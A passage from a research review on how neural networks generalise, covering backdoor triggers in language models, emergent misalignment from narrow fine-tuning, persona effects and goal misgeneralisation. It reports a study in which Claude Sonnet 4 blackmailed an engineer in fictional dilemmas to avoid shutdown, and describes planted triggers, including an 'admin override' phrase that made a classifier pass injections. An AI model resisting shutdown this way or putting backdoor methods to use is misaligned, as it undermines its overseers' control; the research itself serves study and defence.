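The two kinds of network also worked differently inside. In a two-layer transformer that answered *x* − 10, the first layer combined *x* with each anchor separately, and the second layer combined the results. In one that answered *x* − 6, the first layer merged the two anchors before *x* was used, and (3, 4) and (4, 3) had nearly the same representation.

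Zhang and colleagues explain the preference by counting what a network has to learn. A network that composes needs only four operations and one exception. A network that ignores the order of the anchors needs ten results, four for repeated anchors and six for pairs of different ones. A network that memorises everything needs one result for every combination of pair and input. Small starting weights have to grow before the network can compute anything complicated, so the solution with the fewest parts is the easiest to reach. This is a hypothesis, though measurements of the weights fit it. The weights of different units in the first attention layer pointed in only a few directions in networks that composed, but not in the others.

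Zhang and colleagues call the answer *x* − 10 "reasoning" and the answer *x* − 6 "memorizing", but the second label is too harsh, because *x* − 6 also fits a general rule, that order does not matter. All four operations are additions or subtractions, so their order never matters, and the training data contain five other pairs of different anchors in both orders, each pair giving the same result either way. The order rule holds for every training example, while "apply the two operations" has an exception. Which rule is simpler depends on whether one counts exceptions or the separate results to be learned, since composing the operations leaves fewer results to learn.

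Zhang and colleagues found similar results in two tests on artificial language tasks. On SCAN, the set of simple commands that Wilson and Frank also used, networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay generalised better to new combinations than networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. On COGS, which tests new sentence structures, both settings scored over 99% on familiar structures with 20,000 training examples but still differed considerably on new ones. Both tests changed the starting weights and the weight decay together, so their separate effects cannot be determined from these results.

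### A switch that the labels do not need

Networks can also learn to switch between rules when a single rule would fit the data. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits to photographs, as Shah and colleagues had done, but let only the photograph determine the label, which was car, truck, cat or dog. The digit 1 always came with a car or a cat, and the other digit with a truck or a dog. A network could fit these data using only the photographs.

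The trained network used the digit first. On test images that combined every digit with every kind of photograph, it classified 99.73% of those with a 1 as either a car or a cat. It classified 99% of the images with a 1 and a dog as cats. In effect, the network had learned two rules and used the digit to choose between them. With a 1, vehicles are cars and animals are cats, while with the other digit, vehicles are trucks and animals are dogs.

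Its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. But it still labeled vehicles as some kind of vehicle and animals as some kind of animal 97% of the time, nearly as often as the other network (98%).

The loss argument helps explain this, because here every image contains the cue. If the four labels are equally common, guessing among them gives a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 per image. The digit alone halves the number of possible labels and lowers the loss to ln 2 = 0.69. To remove the rest, the network only has to tell a vehicle from an animal. The training data never require it to tell a cat from a dog or a car from a truck, which is harder, as the photograph network's 88% and 98% show.

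Du calls this *hierarchical simplicity bias*: networks use features in order of increasing complexity, as in a decision tree. Du ranks photographs as the most complex, followed by digits and then black squares with one white corner. The pattern also held for digits joined to squares. When the labels followed the digits and the squares narrowed the choice, accuracy on mixed test images was 50%. When the labels followed the simpler of the two features, the networks used only that feature, with 99% accuracy for digits joined to photographs and 100% for squares joined to digits.

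An accuracy of 50% could also come from guessing within each group. To rule this out, Du measured how consistently the network treated each kind of photograph or digit within its group, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for always giving the same answer. The score was 94 for photographs grouped by digit and 78 for digits grouped by square, so the networks used the more complex feature, but only after the simpler one.

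Du then retrained only the last layer of the photograph-and-digit network, using images in which the digit was no longer informative. Accuracy rose from 49% to 68% but stayed well below 88%. This network's final activations seem to have lost some of the information that distinguishes cats from dogs, whereas BERT's activations kept information that BERT did not use. A bias towards one feature during training can therefore limit what the network can recognise afterwards. Du notes that real data would rarely show such an extreme hierarchy, since the digits in this experiment correlate perfectly with groups of labels.

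### Can the data alone reveal a trigger?

In a backdoor dataset, someone has added the switch on purpose. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting language model with the same formula as above. The model draws its output from one distribution if the trigger is in the input and from another if it is not. This seems to make a trigger quite unlike colour or shape.

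In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor trigger is a feature like any other. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 or 0 for each input, which covers "contains the trigger" as well as "has cat ears". A trigger can also look natural. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, which kept every label correct and the pictures plausible. A network trained on this data shifted its predictions towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else.

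Features that nobody planted can also act as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers make a classifier of small photographs more likely to label an image "deer". Without any assumptions, a method that examines a dataset could not distinguish planted patterns from hats or tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every method for finding backdoors relies on an assumption about the trigger's appearance, its effect on accuracy, the network's activations or the ordinary data.

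#### The strongest feature

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the average output of a network on examples with the feature, after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The output here is the *margin*, which is high when the network is confident in the training label. The strength is the gain from one more example:

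*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

Unlike strength in the tournament, this measures how quickly a network picks up a single feature.

A trigger that works must have a high strength *s*(*k*) for some number *k* of trigger examples. Suppose the margin is −4 when the training data contain no trigger examples and 6 when they contain 500. The average gain is then 10/500 = 0.02 per example, so *s*(*k*) must be at least 0.02 for some *k*.

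Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption in eight settings with small colour photographs, training 100,000 networks per setting on random subsets of the data. They estimated the trigger's strength at each training example, then measured how often a randomly chosen example with the trigger scored above a randomly chosen one without it. The figure was at least 97% in seven settings but only 61% in the eighth, close to the 50% expected by chance. In that setting, 5% of the examples had the trigger, and half the data already contained so many of them that adding more changed nothing, so the measured strength was almost zero. When the networks were trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99%. The trigger was therefore the strongest feature only when the amount of training data was such that adding examples with the trigger still had a large effect.

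Their method then removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training images, or a fifth in the setting with saturated strength. Networks retrained on the rest correctly classified 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, compared with 11% to 76% before the removal. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points, since most of the removed images were harmless.

#### How well the premises hold

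*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports the premise that networks acquire trigger-like features from ordinary data. For most kinds of planted trigger, it found natural counterparts in networks trained only on clean data, including publicly available networks. But a particular planted pattern need not affect a network trained without it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), the planted patterns had no more than a chance effect on such networks.

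The claim that the trigger is the strongest feature is less secure, because strength depends on the learner as well as the data. In the tournament, a single planted word had little effect on a probe but could still guide a fine-tuned model. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so there is no reason for a method to favor the planted one. But this changes the question from whether someone planted a feature to how much the feature controls the output. By their account, a rare breed of dog is a strong feature because a few examples quickly improve accuracy on that breed, yet nobody would want to remove those pictures.

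Their conclusion applies to someone who has only the data and assumes nothing, but more information can make a trigger stand out. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of a suspect language model with those of the model it came from and of several clean fine-tuned versions, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the weights had changed with respect to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

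This does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because a set of clean models supplies the knowledge about ordinary features that they say is necessary. It also does not locate the backdoor itself, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

Memorisation might separate triggers from ordinary features as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 6,120 outputs from 12 language models with a planted trigger and compared them with the fine-tuning data. The outputs reproduced examples with the trigger more precisely than ordinary examples. However, the study did not compare triggers with other rare, strong features, which a model might memorise just as well. The effect is also not universal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an expression of obsession with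 a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it.

Khaddaj and colleagues' main argument still holds after these tests. A dataset does not record why an example is in it, so a planted correlation cannot be distinguished from a natural one that looks the same using the data alone. The later work adds that the assumptions needed to tell them apart can be modest.

### The trigger a network learns

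A network trained on a planted trigger could learn any of several cues, just as a network trained on the emails could learn either "Bonjour" or French text. In Lelle's first experiment, the trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (RFCs are a series of technical documents about the internet). Every example with the planted label contained the whole phrase, so the cue could be the word "per", the letters "RFC", a section number, any citation of a technical authority, or the exact string.

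To find out which cue the models had learned, Lelle put 42 different prefixes in front of injections and counted how often the model called them harmless. The table gives the results after training with 25 examples of the phrase, for one Qwen model and for two runs of Llama, a model from another developer, with 1 billion weights:

| Prefix | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The planted phrase | 100% | 90–97% |
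| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Other technical authorities without one | 16% | 54–59% |
| A section number without an authority | 3% | 23–27% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

Qwen had learned to react to "RFC". Removing the section number made little difference, and with more training examples the phrase worked equally well in capitals or lower case. Citations of other standards with the same structure mostly did not trigger the reaction, so the model had not learned the general idea of a technical citation.

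In the two Llama runs, a prefix's success depended largely on its first word. Prefixes that began with the lower-case word "per" worked 89% to 96% of the time, and prefixes that did not begin with those letters worked 6% to 10% of the time. The planted phrase in capitals worked only 5% to 8% of the time. The clearest evidence that Llama was responding to "per" is the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a control. It worked 85% to 90% of the time, because Llama's vocabulary splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is "per". A third run learned the planted phrase only weakly, and the phrase worked about 30% of the time.

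The two models had the same data and training settings, so the difference must come from the models themselves, including their vocabularies and pretraining. It is therefore a difference in inductive bias, as this report defines the term. Tests that used only the planted phrase would not have revealed it.

#### A phrase that stays whole

Lelle then trained Qwen with a longer phrase made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". In three runs, the phrase worked between 67% and 90% of the time. Prefixes unrelated to it worked at most 3% of the time in every category. In the run where the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, changing the final code or replacing "authorized" with "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. No single word became the trigger this time, and the model had apparently learned a combination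 of several words.

Lelle suggests that the model can rely on a single rare word if the phrase contains one, but must use more of the words if they are all common. The Llama result is evidence against this as a general explanation, because Llama relied on the common word "per" rather than the rare "RFC". The two phrases also differ in length and meaning, and an experiment with only one phrase of each kind cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of word rarity.

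The learned cue also seems to change with the amount of data. With 20 examples of the RFC phrase, Qwen reacted to the exact phrase 53% of the time and to other RFC citations 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the figures were 100% and 92%. Lelle interprets this as the model first learning something close to the literal string and later replacing it with the more compact cue. But each of these figures comes from a single model, and results at 20 examples varied widely between seeds.

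#### Parts of a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the same effect with partial triggers. Their models were trained to give a fixed hostile reply whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and added them to new prompts. In Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the reply about half the time, and one of the vertical bars was enough on its own. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights often gave the reply when three or more tokens were present. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to words with similar meanings. The researchers found no clear relation between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method.

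Other studies differ on how broad the learned cue is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also produced the harmful behaviour in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time and "seriously" alone only 21%. Keeping more words of a longer trigger raised the rate. Since different models can learn to respond to different words from the same phrase, results like these probably cannot be combined into one figure for how far triggers generalise.

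It also becomes unclear what finding *the* trigger would mean. Khilar therefore describes the token found by comparing weights as equivalent to the trigger, not as the trigger itself.

#### Many images, one direction

Abad and colleagues looked for the learned cue in the activations of image networks. They averaged a network's activations over images with the planted pattern and over images without it, then took the difference as the backdoor's direction. Moving the activations of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the planted label from 7% to about 90% at six-tenths of the distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

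They then searched for small changes to clean images that would produce the planted label and also move the activations in this direction. The altered images did not contain the planted pattern. Across four kinds of trigger and two architectures, the search succeeded for the following shares of images:

| Images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 92–100% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 80–100% |
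| TinyImageNet, larger images | 63–99% |

Further training reduced the effect of the planted pattern to about chance, but many such changes remained effective. Abad and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a region of its activation space that many inputs can reach, and that the planted pattern is only one way to reach it.

This evidence is weaker than Lelle's. The search tailored a separate change to each image, and such changes can also mislead networks that have no backdoor. The activations moved in the backdoor's direction, but the search explicitly rewarded that movement. A single change that worked on many different images would be better evidence of a shared cue, and Abad and colleagues name this as a next step. Lelle's prefixes meet this standard because each was a fixed text, not adjusted to the model, that worked on many different prompts.

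## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Lelle's Qwen model reacted to citations that never appeared in its training data, so it had learned a broader cue than the planted phrase. A model can also learn a broader behaviour than its training data show. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of medical questions, each with a subtly harmful answer. These examples fit the rules "give bad advice about medicine" and "behave badly everywhere" equally well, because every question is about medicine. To find out which rule the model learned, the developer has to ask it about other subjects.

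In 2025, a group led by Jan Betley discovered by accident that a model fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model broadly *misaligned*, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended. For example, these models typically recommend unnecessary surgery to increase doctors' income, or claim that women should support men as leaders. Experts surveyed before the result was published did not expect it, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

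### Forcing the narrow rule

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why models do not learn only the narrow task. To compare the two outcomes, they needed a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Ordinary fine-tuning of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice did not produce one. When they mixed in good advice from other fields, broad misalignment still appeared even with only a sixth of the examples bad. When they added enough good advice to remove it, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

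| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The method that worked penalises changes outside medicine directly. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

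KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

Here *y* runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.5, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats. Soligo's team trained the model to minimise

loss on bad medical advice + *λ* × KL divergence from the original model outside medicine

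where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. To get text for the second term, they had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a parallel one in another field, such as finance.

A weak penalty only hid the broad behaviour in some models. These models, trained with a smaller *λ*, gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned changes. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not, and the researchers used them for the comparison.

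### Efficiency and stability

Instead of changing the whole model, Soligo's team trained three kinds of small addition to layer 24 of its 48 layers. One was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The other two were *LoRA adapters*, which freeze the original weights *W*₀ and add the product of two thin matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *AB*

The *rank* of an adapter limits how many independent directions the change can have, and the two adapters had ranks of 1 and 32. Training each addition without the penalty gave a general solution, and training it with the penalty gave a narrow one.

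They call a solution *efficient* if it reaches a low loss with a small *norm*, the overall size of the added weights. To measure this, they multiplied each trained addition by a range of factors and recorded the resulting loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions. If simplicity means a small norm for a given loss, the broad rule is simpler.

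A solution is *stable* if small disturbances do little harm. The researchers replaced each set of added weights *x* by

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *εy*

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. With *ε* = 0.6, for example, the result contains 0.8 of the original and 0.6 of the noise, and its length stays the same if *x* and *y* are equally long. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions.

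Finally, they continued training narrow solutions on the bad medical advice without the penalty. Both the steering vector and the adapters drifted back to general misalignment.

This last experiment is the most convincing of the three. The penalty gave the narrow solutions a second objective, so one would expect them to do somewhat worse on the medical data even if narrow rules were no harder to learn. The drift back avoids this problem because by then the training used only the medical data. The opposite experiment, in which adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow, is less informative because the penalty directly punishes broad misalignment.

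Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same norm did. They call this property *significance* and suspect that it reflects what pretraining has made important, though they did no pretraining experiments. They acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not used them to predict how a new dataset will generalise.

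### Why a condition can raise the loss

It is odd that "give bad advice" should fit medical examples better than "give bad advice if the question is medical", since both rules require the same answers to those examples. In online discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the model may apply the condition imperfectly. Suppose a model without a condition gives each bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A model with a condition gives it 0.92 when it recognises the question as medical, for a loss of 0.083, but only 0.001 when it does not, for a loss of 6.9. If it misses one medical question in a hundred, its average loss is

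0.99 × 0.083 + 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.15

The conditional model does better on 99 questions out of 100 and still has the higher average loss.

This effect can occur even without outright mistakes. A question about jaw pain, for example, could count as medical or dental. A model that assigns 95% probability to the condition applying must keep some probability for the good answer, while a model without a condition can put all its probability on the bad one.

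The obvious objection to this hypothesis is that language models recognise medical questions very well. Because every training question is medical, a model could also treat all doubtful cases as medical without increasing its training loss. Even this broader condition would exclude a question about which historical figures to invite to dinner. The hypothesis predicts that a narrowly trained model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question looks less medical. This prediction is testable, but it was not tested in the discussion.

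The rule-switching datasets suggest a simpler reason that does not depend on mistakes. On those datasets, a network that ignored the cue kept getting some training examples wrong, which eventually forced it to learn the condition. The medical dataset contains no examples that a model without a condition gets wrong, so learning one would do little to reduce the loss.

Neither explanation shows why bad medical advice and sexist remarks should belong to one behaviour. Perhaps characters in the pretraining text who do one harmful thing often do others, so a single change to the model affects all the harmful behaviours. This is plausible, but testing it would again require pretraining experiments.

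### Old bird names and harmless facts

Harmless training examples can also have broad effects. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a species of bird and the model answers with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states. Betley and colleagues call such results *weird generalisation*.

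Other datasets had similar effects. A model trained on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Training on harmless facts can also give a model a harmful *persona*, a consistent pattern of behaviour that fits a short description. Betley and colleagues collected 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. No single fact is harmful or identifies him. A model trained to give these facts about itself took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers could also restrict the persona to prompts with distinctive formatting. To do this, they used that formatting in the Hitler examples and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97%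 of the data. Checking the examples one at a time for harmful content would not reveal the problem.

#### Triggers that never appear in training

The formatting is an ordinary trigger, since it appears in the training data. In an *inductive backdoor*, neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2* and the later films. In the first film, set in 1984, the same actor plays a malevolent robot. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, the opposite of those it was trained on.

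A second experiment used strings of digits that contained a US president's number in a fixed position. The string 57201609, for instance, contains 16 and stands for Abraham Lincoln, the sixteenth president. The model learned to act like certain presidents when it saw their strings, and the researchers then tested it on presidents they had left out, which it handled correctly with some random seeds but not others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, without a matching change in the training loss. As with the grammar experiments, researchers could not tell from the training loss which rule a run had learned.

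### Prior times likelihood

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule, weighting each way the model might behave by its prior times its likelihood. They compare a modern assistant, a nineteenth-century persona, and a persona that is nineteenth-century only when the subject is birds. The likelihood rules out the modern assistant, which would almost never give only outdated names. If it gave each old name with probability 0.01, and the other two did so with probability 0.5, the 208 examples would be 50²⁰⁸, or about 10³⁵³, times as likely under either of the other two.

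But the broad persona and the birds-only persona give the old names the same probability, so the choice between them depends on the prior, as it did for Boolean functions that fit the same training set.

Betley and colleagues suggest two reasons why the prior might favour the broad persona. The birds-only version might need a larger norm, as narrow misalignment did. GPT-4.1's pretraining text probably contains many nineteenth-century speakers and none who are Victorian only about birds, so the model should represent nineteenth-century speakers better. Short fine-tuning with LoRA would then mostly reuse representations the model already has.

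Betley and colleagues rightly describe this explanation as *post hoc*. Nobody measured the prior in the bird experiment. If the model had used old names only for birds, one could have explained that equally well by assuming a higher prior for the birds-only persona. Predicting a result requires a measure of the prior that does not depend on the fine-tuned model's behaviour. They propose measuring the norms of the competing solutions and varying the earlier training data. The explanation also does not show why different seeds led to different results in the experiment with the presidents, where the data and the pretrained model were the same.

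### The same effect from a prompt

If fine-tuning works by providing evidence for a persona, examples in a prompt might work the same way. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in 2026 by putting harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, leaving its weights unchanged. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name, parents and birth. After about 15, it nearly always did.

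They treat prompts and fine-tuning as additions to the same total:

log odds of a persona = prior log odds + evidence from fine-tuning + evidence from the prompt

This leads to an S-shaped curve. If the log odds started at −6 and each fact added 1, the probability of the persona would be 2% after two facts, 50% after six and 98% after ten.

The model's answers to unrelated questions are better evidence of a broad change than its answering "Hitler" after a series of facts about his life, which could be a correct completion of the pattern. On five unrelated questions, the model's average alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 92 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74. Berczi and colleagues have not settled whether the model is knowingly imitating a character, and early findings suggest that this varies between answers.

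Evidence against the persona also had roughly the effect the formula predicts. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on the Hitler facts for two passes through the data, prompts containing normal assistant answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, they restored only 14%.

The results for a version with a formatting trigger are harder to explain. Normal answers with the trigger's formatting reduced the Hitler answers from 60% to zero, while normal answers without it raised them to 72%. Berczi and colleagues infer that the model keeps separate beliefs for prompts with and without the trigger, but if it did, the answers without the formatting should have had no effect. Each measurement used about 100 answers, so the rise could be partly due to chance.

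Prompting with up to 90 examples produced no broad changes for the bird names, the German cities or the Israeli dishes. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this is because these facts do not point to a single, well-known persona. But fine-tuning on the same datasets did produce broad changes, so a weak prior cannot be the whole explanation. Either prompting and fine-tuning differ in how strongly they use the same evidence, or they draw on different priors.

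### Predicting how far the behaviour spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurement that does predict broad changes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data tended to produce less harmful answers. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each combination, so the relationship is probably weaker for a single prompt and a layer chosen in advance.

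If the bad behaviour fades with distance from the training data, as this result suggests, "behave badly everywhere" is too broad a description of what the models learn. Data format also matters. When Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as computer code, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Soligo's team had found that the activations of models trained on different harmful datasets shifted in nearly the same direction, with similarities above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. But Li and colleagues found a similarity of −0.04 between models trained on medical advice and on insecure code, so there may be no single "evil" behaviour that all harmful data switch on.

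*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to details of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length and largely disappeared once the researchers equalised the lengths.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compare how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves inside and outside the training domain. They first convert each rate to a position on the bell curve, *z*, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The rates then lie close to a straight line:

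*z*(outside) ≈ *α* + *β* × *z*(inside)

For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across five models and many training settings. The researchers have to fit a separate line for each pair of domains, using results from fine-tuned models, so a line can predict how another model will behave but not how a new kind of data will affect behaviour. When they left out one model and predicted its unsafe answers from the others, the line typically accounted for 67% of the variation.

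Weight decay and the rank of the LoRA adapters hardly changed the slope *β*. Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. In the same medical example, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. If misbehaviour inside the domain rises from 50% to 84% and the rate outside starts at 16%, the outside rate rises to 36% with a slope of 0.63 and to 26% with a slope of 0.37. The same data can therefore change behaviour more or less broadly depending on which layers are trained. Sycophancy was an exception, and spread almost completely whichever layers changed.

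### Training that stays narrow

Fine-tuned behaviour sometimes stays close to its training context without any penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models under 15 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One behaviour they trained was mentioning goblins in every answer. When trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other system prompts, but when trained under some others, it stayed largely with the training prompt.

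Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how close each system prompt is to the model's default persona, the one it shows without special instructions. They measured this distance in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Greater distance correlated with narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in a Qwen model and 0.59 in a Llama model. They also changed the distance by first training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When the model then learned sycophancy under the playful prompt, sycophancy was 5.6 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, compared with 26 points without the initial training. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Closeness to the default persona therefore seems to be one cause of broad learning, but not the only one.

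Narrow learning is a problem when developers want a behaviour to apply broadly. *Alignment training* is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend in every situation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its effects frequently fail to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's language model, often affect only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey's claim is a general judgement from a statement of research priorities, but another Anthropic study gives figures for one such case.

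In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant never took the unethical option lowered the rate only to 15%.

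The rate fell to 3% after training on responses in which the assistant discussed its values more often, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Yet training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. A model could fit such data by learning how to act in one kind of situation.

It worked better to train on quite different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this material improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

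Kutasov and colleagues think Claude falls back on expectations from pretraining when its alignment training does not cover a situation. The test dilemmas resemble the start of a dramatic story, and many stories about AI systems involve misbehaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

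These experiments come close to the test that Betley and colleagues proposed, since they change what a model learns before fine-tuning and then measure its later behaviour. They do not isolate the prior's effect on generalisation, because the stories also encourage good behaviour directly. A cleaner test would change the earlier training, keep the ambiguous fine-tuning data the same, and check whether the model switches from the narrow rule to the broad one.

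## Rewards that fit more than one goal

Reinforcement learning makes a network, here called an *agent*, more likely to repeat actions that earned high scores, or *rewards*. The same rewards can fit several goals, just as the same labels can fit several rules. For example, if an agent earns points for touching a coin that always lies at the end of the level, it earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to go to the end.

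### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this problem in CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one.

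The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, so they may not have ignored it completely.

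A few exceptions in training made a large difference, as counterexamples did in supervised training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. Small changes in the coin's position can also be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner, the agents kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

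The goal can also be ambiguous between two visual features. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102), so it favoured colour over shape, like the image classifiers. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested more than 100 training sequences in over 250 new environments and also report that salient features influence generalisation.

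An agent may even pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In one game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

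"Go to the end" is one interpretation of what the CoinRun agents did. They could instead have been heading for the tall wall next to the coin, though further tests favoured "move right". Each agent had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. A single named goal may describe an agent's behaviour but not everything it has learned.

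### When the grader's approval is the goal

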